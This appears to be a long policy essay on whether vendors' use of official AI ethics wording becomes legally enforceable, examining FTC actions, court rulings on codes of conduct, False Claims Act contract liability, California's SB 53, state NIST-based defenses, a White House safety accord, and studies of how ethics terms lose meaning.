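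The FTC never announced a case against HireVue, so we don't know whether the argument would have succeeded. EPIC (2021) reported that in January 2021 HireVue said it would stop using facial analysis to assess candidates because the technology "wasn't worth the concern". HireVue continued to analyse speech, intonation and behaviour, which EPIC considered just as risky. The complaint may have contributed to the change, but HireVue acknowledged a public outcry, and newspapers had been criticising face-scanning interviews since before EPIC filed. The episode is better evidence that bad publicity can make a vendor change its product than that the OECD principles have legal force.

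### Codes of conduct in court

Courts have often refused to treat a company's ethical language as a promise, which is the strongest objection to the view that borrowed wording binds. Most of these rulings come from shareholder lawsuits. Typically, the plaintiff bought shares, later learned that the company had broken its own code of conduct, and argued that the code was a false statement to investors.

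Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an inquiry found that he had violated the company's standards of business conduct. Shareholders sued, pointing out that Hewlett-Packard had publicly promoted those standards while Hurd was breaking them. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled for the company. It called such a code "inherently aspirational", a statement of how people ought to behave and not a guarantee that they will. The judges were also reluctant to turn every code violation into securities fraud when regulators practically require listed companies to have a code.

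The health insurer Cigna won a similar case in 2019. Its code of ethics had described its commitment to integrity and legal compliance, and the federal agency that runs Medicare later suspended new enrolments in its Medicare plans after finding serious failures. A different appeals court called the statements in the code a "textbook example" of puffery. "Committed to responsible AI" closely resembles those statements, and a vendor accused of breaking that commitment would cite both rulings.

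But companies can still be sued over statements in their codes of conduct. Signet, which owns the jewellery chains Kay and Jared, said in its code that it based employment decisions on merit. Former employees alleged that senior managers had made women's careers depend on sexual favours. In 2018 a federal judge in New York allowed shareholders to pursue a claim over the statement, because the alleged conduct directly contradicted it. Signet settled in 2020 for $240 million, although the settlement also covered claims about its customer loans.

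Shareholder cases are an imperfect guide to advertising law. Shareholders must prove that a company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result, but the FTC doesn't have to prove either. Buyers may also have better reasons than investors to rely on an ethical claim. An employer that uses biased hiring software can itself be sued for discrimination, so it has a direct interest in whether the vendor's fairness claims are true.

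*Kasky v. Nike* is the best-known attempt to apply advertising law to a company's statements about its ethics. In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of its Asian suppliers in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials. It said, among other things, that the factories' workers were paid in line with local law and protected from physical abuse. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's laws on unfair competition and false advertising. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate and that the First Amendment fully protected its statements.

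In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three. The majority held that the company's statements could count as commercial speech, which has weaker protection, because Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike then settled by giving $1.5 million to a labour-monitoring group, and no court ever ruled on whether its statements were false. In 2004 California's voters restricted such suits to people who had themselves lost money or property.

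The ruling helps anyone who wants to hold AI vendors to their principles, because a company cannot escape advertising law by putting its claims in a press release or an ethics report. But it does not make vague claims enforceable. Nike had made claims about wages and physical abuse that an inspector could check, whereas the judges in the Hewlett-Packard and Cigna cases saw only general expressions of good intent.

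### The European rule on codes of conduct

European law addresses the same problem explicitly. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a company misleads consumers when it breaks a commitment in a code of conduct it has agreed to be bound by, if three conditions are met. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not just aspirational. The company must have indicated in its marketing or other commercial dealings that the code binds it. And the breach must be likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made.

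Most of the OECD principles are so heavily qualified that they would not count as firm commitments under the European rule. A vendor would be much easier to hold to its word if it turned one of them into a fixed commitment, such as having an outside auditor test every release for bias and publish the results. In practice, the European rule and the American doctrine of puffery exclude nearly the same promises, but under the European rule companies know in advance which kind of promise counts.

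The directive also bans some claims outright. A company may not say that it has signed a code when it hasn't, or that a public body has endorsed a code when none has, and the authorities do not need to show that either claim affected anyone's decision. These bans suit AI marketing, since a false claim to have signed the G7's code is easy to check. Courts and regulators can also order a company to produce evidence for its factual claims, much as the FTC does, and the EU has added stricter rules for environmental claims. But the directive protects only consumers, so it does not cover the sale of hiring software to an employer or cameras to a police force, where much of the official wording appears.

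### Enforcement since 2025

The FTC can set aside its own orders. In 2024 it sued Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews containing facts the user never supplied. The FTC alleged that the tool's only likely use was to help subscribers post fake reviews, and its order barred Rytr from selling any review-writing service for 20 years. On December 22, 2025, about a year after the order became final, the commission set it aside. According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, this was the first FTC action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to review past orders and undo those that unduly burden AI innovation.

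The reversal does not weaken the rule that the FTC applied to IntelliVision. The FTC had accused Rytr of giving other people the means to deceive, not of falsely advertising its own product. Ferguson had dissented from the original action, arguing that the tool also had lawful uses and that nobody had alleged Rytr knew of any deception. Inside Privacy reads the new order as a sign that he prefers cases against companies that misrepresent what their AI can do. The FTC has brought such cases under his chairmanship, and in 2025 it finalised an order against Workado, which had exaggerated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text.

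The commission's 2026 orders involving Cox Media Group also concerned a factual claim, like the number of faces in IntelliVision's training data. The American broadcaster had marketed a service called "Active Listening" to advertisers, saying that AI could pick up relevant conversations through phones and other devices and use them to target advertising. The buyers were businesses, so the orders are also relevant to vendors that sell AI only to employers or governments.

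The FTC's much broader *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July 2026, is about companies that steer a model's answers towards goals they haven't disclosed. President Trump had ordered a statement on the subject in December 2025, and the FTC (2026) approved the proposal by two votes to none.

According to the FTC, AI companies have told consumers in their marketing, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. Its evidence includes slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion". The agency says consumers believe this, and cites a finding that they accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Under this theory, a company misleads consumers if it secretly designs its system to serve another goal.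 Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that unintentional errors caused by the technology's limits, usually called hallucinations, generally fall outside the theory.

The FTC would apply the same reasoning to companies that alter answers to obey a state law. Its main example is Colorado's AI Act, which can make AI companies liable when their customers' use of a system leads to discriminatory outcomes. A company could avoid deception by disclosing that it alters answers, but not in the fine print. According to the FTC's summary, reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the disclosure must make clear that the company puts other objectives ahead of those its customers asked for or would expect. The agency adds that federal law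 may override state laws that require what it considers deception.

Sayyed agrees with parts of this, including that motive is irrelevant and that buried disclaimers don't work. But he considers the quoted slogans puffery, and says the FTC would need surveys or similar evidence for each company to show that consumers find a specific promise in its slogans. He argues that the 90% figure shows that people rely on AI answers, not what they believe about how companies train their models. The FTC concedes that AI systems normally pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this.

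Sayyed also objects that the FTC applies the theory selectively. Its examples of deceptive steering include steering to promote equity or to avoid disparate impact, meaning outcomes that fall more heavily on one group. Yet it exempts undisclosed refusals made for cybersecurity reasons, which frustrate the user in the same way.

Consumer and civil liberties groups object to the proposal on different grounds. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that obeying a state law against AI harms deceives nobody, and that only Congress can override such laws. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate, which is a strong point in some cases. If software misreads one group's faces more often than another's, correcting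 the fault improves accuracy and doesn't steer the system away from what users want. In other cases a developer does have to give up some overall accuracy to equalise error rates, and the FTC's question about disclosure is then reasonable.

Free speech is the other main objection. Keith Fentonmiller's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026) argues that what the FTC calls steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects. He recalls that in 2004 the agency declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the news coverage. He also notes that the proposal identifies no deceived consumers. The FTC doesn't need to find one to win a deception case, but the lack of examples is a fair criticism of a new policy for a whole industry. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's worry about conflicting state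 laws, but its comment to the agency opposes what it calls "algorithmic speech policing".

For vendors that borrow official wording, Sayyed's point about puffery matters most. If the FTC can find an implied promise of objectivity in "Meet your thinking partner", it could as easily find an implied promise of testing in "committed to responsible AI", and much language that now seems safe would become enforceable. Yet the proposal could also count against companies that act on the official principles. The Pentagon's principles call for deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, and the OECD's include fairness. A vendor that adjusted its system's answers for those reasons might have to disclose this prominently to customers, and a general statement that it values fairness would probably not be enough.

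The public comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed. Even if the FTC finalizes it, a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can issue, according to the law firm BCLP in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). To win a contested case, the FTC would still have to prove that a particular company's words were likely to mislead its customers.

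## The case that borrowed wording binds: contracts and statutes

In a deception case, the FTC has to prove what customers understood by a vendor's words. A contract can define those words in advance, and a statute can penalise a false statement even if no customer relied on it. Contracts and statutes have begun to give AI principles legal force, although they usually require disclosure rather than fairness or truthfulness itself.

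### How the False Claims Act would apply

The simplest way to make a principle binding is to copy it into a contract. If the seller breaks the clause, the buyer can demand a correction, withhold payment or end the contract. When the buyer is the US government, lying about compliance can also violate the False Claims Act. Under that law, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the proceeds. That could matter a lot for AI, since an engineer may be the only person who knows that a model's records are missing.

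The Pentagon's 2020 principles don't trigger any of this by themselves. Crowell & Moring's *The JAIC Rolls Out DoD's Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) told the law firm's clients that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would coordinate putting the principles into practice.

But suppose the Army writes one of the principles into a contract for software that finds vehicles in drone footage. The company certifies that its system is "traceable" and sends an invoice every month. A year later an auditor asks which images the company used to train the current version. The company can't account for a third of them, because it bought them from a broker who kept no records. To win under the Act, the government would have to prove that the certification was false, that the company knew it was false, and that the falsehood mattered to the government's decision to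 pay.

Falsity would be the hardest of these to prove. Under the 2020 principle, relevant personnel should have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, with auditable data sources. The company could argue that this doesn't require a record of every image, and might well win. If the clause had required a log showing the origin of each dataset and the date of each retraining, the missing records would make the certification plainly false.

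The Act covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but not honest mistakes. An email in which an engineer warned managers about the broker's images would be damaging. The vagueness of "traceable" would help the company less here, because the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2023, in a case about the drug prices that pharmacies reported, that a company's knowledge depends on what it believed when it submitted the claim. A contractor that privately thought its system untraceable couldn't rely on a generous definition that its lawyers found later.

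The false statement must also be material, meaning that it could naturally influence the decision to pay. In 2016 the Supreme Court called this standard "demanding" and said that labelling a requirement as a condition of payment is relevant but not decisive. If the Army learned about the missing records and kept paying, that would be strong evidence that traceability wasn't material. An agency that ignores its own AI principles therefore weakens its case against a contractor that breaks them.

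### Cybersecurity as a precedent

Defense contractors already face this kind of liability for cybersecurity, where the standard is far more precise. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, publishes a list of 110 security requirements called SP 800-171. NIST cannot fine a company for ignoring the list, but the Pentagon's contract clauses required contractors to implement it by the end of 2017. Later clauses also required them to report a score for their progress, from −203 to 110.

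LOGZONE, a Navy logistics contractor, gave its own security a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors gave it −170 in February 2024. According to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026), the company settled allegations that it billed the Navy while knowing it had not implemented all the requirements. Its security may have deteriorated in the more than two years between the scores, but a fall of 280 points would be extraordinary.

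The case against MORSE Corp, which settled for $4.6 million in 2025 (Mintz, 2026), shows what can count as evidence of knowledge. MORSE had reported a score of 104. A consultant then told the company that the true figure was −142, but MORSE left the old score in place for almost a year.

Liability can also reach companies that never deal with the government directly. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining firm, paid $421,234 over poorly protected drawings of parts it made for defense contractors. The Department of Justice alleged that the firm knew the security requirements applied to suppliers like it. JD Supra's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* reports that analysts consider this the first such settlement with a subcontractor. A firm that supplied only a model or training data to a larger contractor could face a similar claim if the AI clauses covered subcontractors.

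These cases have become more common. Nine of the 15 cybersecurity settlements in JD Supra's count came in fiscal year 2025. Large companies have settled too, as the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) shows. The aerospace contractor ILC settled for $13 million in November 2026 without admitting liability, according to Starks's *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (2026). ILC's former director of cybersecurity had brought the allegations. Crowell & Moring calls the payment the largest in any public settlement of this kind.

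None of these cases concerned AI principles, and it seems no reported settlement under the Act has. Opportunities for such a case are growing, though, as Fina and Suzor (2025), in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, put the potential value of federal AI contracts at about $356 million in fiscal year 2022 and $4.6 billion a year later. The government may also be willing to bring one, since Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the current administration as using the Act broadly to pursue its policy goals. But more contracts won't by themselves produce cases as simple as LOGZONE's, where the government could compare two scores on the same scale, because no such scale exists for "traceable".

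### The Unbiased AI Principles

The clearest attempt to turn AI principles into contract terms began in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told agencies to buy only large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
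- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order counts "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the social agendas to keep out, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains. A vendor that calls its product "unbiased" could therefore be promising something quite different under the order than under the Pentagon's "equitable" principle.

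The budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to put the principles into every new solicitation for a large language model and, where practicable, into existing contracts. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

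An agency that wants more information can ask about the developer's standing instructions to the model, its content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal one. It should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. The memo lists bias tests among the extra information that an agency may request, so Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstates the requirement when it describes the memo as directing vendors to measure and disclose political bias.

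Vought also tells agencies to label certain requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". An agency can end the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and under the order the vendor then bears the cost of removing the system. The label would also help the government in a False Claims Act case. But it covers only the disclosure requirements, so a vendor that invented bias test results would risk a case much like LOGZONE's, while one whose chatbot got a historical date wrong could fix the fault.

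The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it there. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. In a letter that May, the Department of Energy (2026) called them principles that agencies "must enforce in their procurement".

AI companies began to say more about political bias around this time, but it is hard to tell how much the order influenced them. In October 2025 OpenAI published a method for measuring political bias in ChatGPT. A month later Anthropic published a test of what it called even-handedness, which gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints and compares the answers. The memo, issued in December, mentions "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias evaluation, so the government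 may have taken the idea from industry. A vendor also used "truth-seeking" before the government did. Elon Musk said in April 2023, more than two years before the order, that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI".

Supporters and critics of the order disagree about whether "truth-seeking" can work as a contract term. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, told the Associated Press that the order was fairly light-touch because it required developers to disclose how they steer a model without banning particular outputs. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth". The linguist Philip Seargeant told TechCrunch that language is never neutral, which would make the second principle impossible to satisfy fully.

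Parts of the first principle are testable. An agency could ask a model a few hundred questions on which the evidence conflicts and count how often it acknowledges the conflict. Courts also regularly enforce vague terms such as "good faith". "Ideological dogmas" is much harder to apply, because people who disagree about a political question often disagree about which answers are dogma and which are fact, and the official who decides works for a president from one side. Chilson is right that the memo mostly avoids this problem through document requests. That makes the clause workable, but the enforceable promise is considerably smaller than "truth-seeking" suggests.

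### California's SB 53

California has made AI developers legally responsible for statements about their own safety rules. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. As Latham & Watkins explains, these large developers must adopt, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people.

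The law leaves the level of protection largely to the company. But according to Mintz (2025), the company must disclose how it has "incorporated national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer that mentions NIST's work in its framework therefore has to explain how it uses that work.

SB 53 also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny. The framework sets out what the company promised, so the attorney general doesn't have to survey consumers about what a slogan means. The law protects employees from retaliation for reporting misleading safety claims but, unlike the False Claims Act, doesn't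 offer them a share of the penalty.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level. OpenAI said those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not.

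According to Fortune (2026), The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it had not announced an investigation.

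OpenAI wrote the disputed passage itself, and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith gives a company some protection when its own wording is ambiguous. A regulator pursuing such cases would need staff who understand the models. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

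### Legal defenses for following NIST

Some states legally protect companies that follow official guidance. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review, provided it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

No one yet knows how much "substantially" requires. NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and it doesn't define a minimum level of compliance. A brochure that calls a product "NIST-aligned" would be of little use in court without records of what the company did. An outside assessment like the one Workday obtained from Coalfire would be better evidence, though a court would still have to decide whether the company had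 done enough.

The Texas defense also has limited value because the act creates only narrow liability. The act bans a fairly short list of intentional abuses, such as developing an AI system in order to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. The defense would not help a vendor in a suit under federal discrimination law, such as *Mobley v. Workday*.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which imposed much wider duties, offered a defense to companies that had found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework or a comparable one. But the legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then took up a narrower replacement, so companies cannot count on the original defense.

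Both laws, as passed, refer to the latest version of NIST's guidance. This keeps the legal standard up to date, but it also lets a federal agency change the meaning of a state law. A company could gain or lose a defense in Texas because NIST revised its guidance. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

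### Whether companies will promise less

If companies can be punished for breaking a promise, they have a reason to promise less. SB 53 is particularly open to this objection because each developer writes its own framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law basically asks companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

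Still, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a plan, whereas a vendor worried about advertising law can say nothing. If the developer weakens its plan, anyone can compare the two versions. A modest promise that the company keeps is also more useful to a customer than an ambitious one that it ignores. Customers would lose out, however, if the company followed legal advice to drop a promise it would have kept. The good-faith exception should reduce that risk, though cautious lawyers may not rely on it.

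The objection is weaker for contracts, because the buyer has a large say in what the seller must promise. LOGZONE could not have expected to keep its contracts on the same terms if it had offered to meet only half of the security requirements. A vendor can refuse the government's conditions, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, but it may lose the business. Demanding terms can also drive suppliers away, but a clause requiring specific records would probably deter fewer of them than the unlimited software rights that some of Bowne's interviewees objected to.

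State laws that offer a defense based on NIST's framework have the opposite effect, since a company gains protection by doing more to follow it. But a company could do that work, keep the records for its lawyers and leave the subject out of its marketing.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed in September 2026, creates no legal requirements. It is still a pledge, like the voluntary commitments AI companies made at the White House in 2023. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee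 that receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, criticises the accord for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

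The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on five. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
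| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the pledge easier to check, because by January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But they don't answer Wheeler's criticism. The standards due in January are internal, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Even the board meeting is only something the companies "will aim to" hold, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

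The accord acknowledges that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Parts of it could become enforceable sooner. If a company writes the four layers into its SB 53 framework, a materially false statement about following them would be unlawful in California. A federal agency could make an outside audit a condition of buying a model, as the budget office did with disclosures about bias. If a company falsely told customers it had hired an auditor, the FTC could test that claim like any other factual claim. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force and attended the meeting that set the deadlines.

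## The case that the words lose their meaning as they spread

A contract or statute can define "traceable" for the parties it covers, but everyone else can use the word as they like. Critics of principle-based ethics think this freedom explains why such words spread so widely. Their complaint combines two problems, either of which can occur without the other. Ambiguity lets people who want incompatible things endorse the same word, and phrases become less informative as careless companies copy them from careful ones. "We test every release for bias" is reasonably clear, but buyers would learn nothing from it if every vendor wrote it whether or not it was true.

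### One word for several requirements

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena documented the ambiguity in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). They searched in five languages for documents that set out ethical principles for AI and found 84, including 19 from companies and 18 from government agencies. They coded the passages on ethics and sorted them into 11 principles. None of the 11 appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half:

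| Principle | Documents (of 84) | What the documents disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Whether to disclose source code, the use of data, a system's limitations or who is responsible for it |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether it means reducing bias, respecting diversity or giving people a right to appeal |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Which harms count, from bodily injury and discrimination to the loss of skills |
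| Responsibility | 60 | Who must answer for AI, and whether an AI system itself ever could |
| Privacy | 47 | Whether to protect it through technical design, public awareness or regulation |

Some of these differences are only of emphasis, since a company could publish both its source code and its system's limitations. Others seem to follow the authors' interests. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions, which they can carry out without giving outsiders access. Companies also wrote about discrimination much less than about fairness or bias. Of the three terms, discrimination has the most established legal meaning, and it is what the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* allege.

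Even the agreement on headings may be weaker than the counts suggest. Jobin and colleagues' category of transparency included "communication" and "showing", so two of the 73 documents counted under it could have little in common. Their search ended in April 2019, a month before ministers adopted the OECD principles, so the review doesn't show whether later authors settled on the OECD's meanings.

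*Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, which compares several reviews of this kind, reports that justice and fairness is the only principle they all treat as core. Its definitions can conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. A tool that selects exactly those 70 people makes no mistakes about either group, which is one meaning of "fair". But it selects 50% of one group and 20% of the other, so it is unfair if fairness means equal selection rates. To equalise the rates and still choose 70 people, the tool would have to take 35 from each group. It would then reject at least 15 qualified people from the first group and accept at least 15 unqualified people from the second.

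With these numbers, a tool can have equal selection rates and equal error rates only if it is as likely to select an unqualified applicant as a qualified one, and nobody would buy such a tool. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a thoughtful engineer would pick a plausible measure of fairness, apply it and tell people which one it was. A vendor that writes only "fair" hasn't told people which measure it used. Citing an official list doesn't always make the meaning clear, since the Pentagon's two versions of "equitable" differ over whether to "avoid" unintended bias or "minimize" it.

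### How a phrase stops telling vendors apart

In another invented example, 30 of 100 vendors test their products for bias. At first, mostly careful companies use the phrase "committed to responsible AI." Later almost every vendor uses it, so the phrase gives buyers less information about which products have been tested.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors that test for bias | 30 | 30 |
| Of those, how many use the phrase | 24 | 30 |
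| Of the other 70, how many use the phrase | 7 | 63 |
| Share of the phrase's users that test | 77% (24 of 31) | 32% (30 of 93) |
| Share of non-users that test | 9% (6 of 69) | 0% (0 of 7) |

A buyer who knows nothing about a vendor should put the chance that it tests at 30%. Seeing the phrase raises that to 77% in the early period but only to 32% in the late period, although the same number of vendors test and the phrase may mean what it always did. Its absence is more informative in the late period, because none of the seven vendors that omit it tests. Careful vendors therefore can't drop the phrase in protest without looking worse, even though using it now barely helps them.

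The 63 careless vendors adopt the phrase because it costs them nothing. In economists' models of signalling, a claim separates good sellers from bad ones only if it costs the bad ones more to make. Legal penalties could create that difference. If a regulator began to punish false uses and 56 of the 63 dropped the phrase, 30 of the 37 vendors still using it, or 81%, would be ones that test. But as long as courts treat the vaguest phrases as puffery, careless vendors can keep using them without penalty, which gives buyers even less reason to rely on those phrases.

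The example shows how the words can lose their meaning as they spread, but not how widely this has happened. To measure that, someone would have to compare what a large sample of vendors do with what they write.

The wording of AI principles is easy to copy. Schiff and colleagues report that by 2019 more than 20 firms, including Workday, had published principles or similar documents on responsible AI. They quote Google's principle as "Avoid creating or reinforcing AI bias" and that of Futurice, a Finnish consultancy, as "avoid creating or reinforcing bias". Futurice may or may not have copied Google. Schiff and colleagues complain that such documents often don't explain what the company will do differently. Their criticism of Salesforce seems a little harsh, since the company wrote that it tests models with diverse data sets, and a customer could ask to see those tests.

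They also warn against assuming bad faith. Some people in a company care about ethics and others about reputation, and the company may have published its procedures elsewhere or still be working them out. But even if all 63 careless vendors in the example sincerely intended to start testing next year, a buyer would still learn almost nothing from the phrase.

A company can also use one word less over time and rely on another. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) traced OpenAI's vocabulary from December 2015 to July 2025. They collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of its website and reviewed 180 publications it had written or co-written. They used software to count terms for 75 concepts and group related phrases into themes, then read the texts that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

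OpenAI rarely used the word "ethics". Only 16 of its web articles (3.8%) contained the word or a related form, and 11 of those contained it once. The article with the most mentions announced a new compliance chief, whose previous job title at Uber included the word. It appeared more often in OpenAI's publications, which are mainly for researchers, at 31 of 180 (17.2%). In 2024, the peak year, the web articles mentioned ethics seven times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times. OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text.

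Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found significant ethics washing, but word counts can't establish this without evidence of how the companies behave. They themselves ask future researchers to compare companies' statements with their technical practice. A company that hardly mentions ethics is also an odd example of ethics washing, though it could use the word "safety" for the same purpose.

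Their comparison of audiences is more useful. Articles for the public group subjects such as governance, security and transparency under safety, whereas the publications keep them further apart. This suggests that a term becomes less precise as the readership widens. But some of the newer phrases, such as "safety testing" and "safety check", name activities that an outsider can ask about. OpenAI's change of vocabulary may have left out questions of justice and labour while making some of its remaining claims easier to check.

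The study also shows that word counts can mislead. "Policy" appeared 143 times in the 2017 web articles and 122 times in the 2024 ones, but in 2017 OpenAI mostly used the word in its technical sense, the rule by which a trained program chooses its next action. The similar counts are therefore not good evidence of steady interest in government.

### What buyers can still learn

Specific questions might distinguish vendors if general phrases no longer do. Local governments in the United States have tried this through the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies. Its AI FactSheet contains 23 open-ended questions for vendors on subjects such as training data, performance and governance, and the coalition publishes the answers in a registry. In practice, a vendor has to complete the FactSheet to join the coalition or sell to its members.

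In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined how well the questions work. They interviewed nine people from vendors with 200 employees or fewer and ten from public agencies, including procurement specialists and privacy officers. They also analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors completed by October 2025. Two researchers scored how much information the answers gave, using a three-point scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology.

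Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on use and its limits. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, ten got the middle one, and seven gave a substantive answer. More than half reported no performance results (21 or 22 vendors; both numbers appear in the paper). Of the 21, 18 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a figure. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a city could not easily compare two products.

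Many vendors' answers read like the brochures that the FactSheet was supposed to improve on. One vendor wrote that its data was "collected with proprietary methods". Another promised that its "thoughtful design" let customers use AI "safely, responsibly, and ethically". One answered a question about how well its product performed by reporting how much time the product saved on writing reports. The FactSheet also has a space where vendors can share information about their responsible AI strategy. Many left it blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

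The interviews help explain why. Vendors often saw the FactSheet as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some public employees wanted something similar, and one cared only whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked. Vendors also worried that competitors could use public records laws to obtain anything a vendor told a government. Many vendors had built their products on another company's model, so they couldn't describe its training data.

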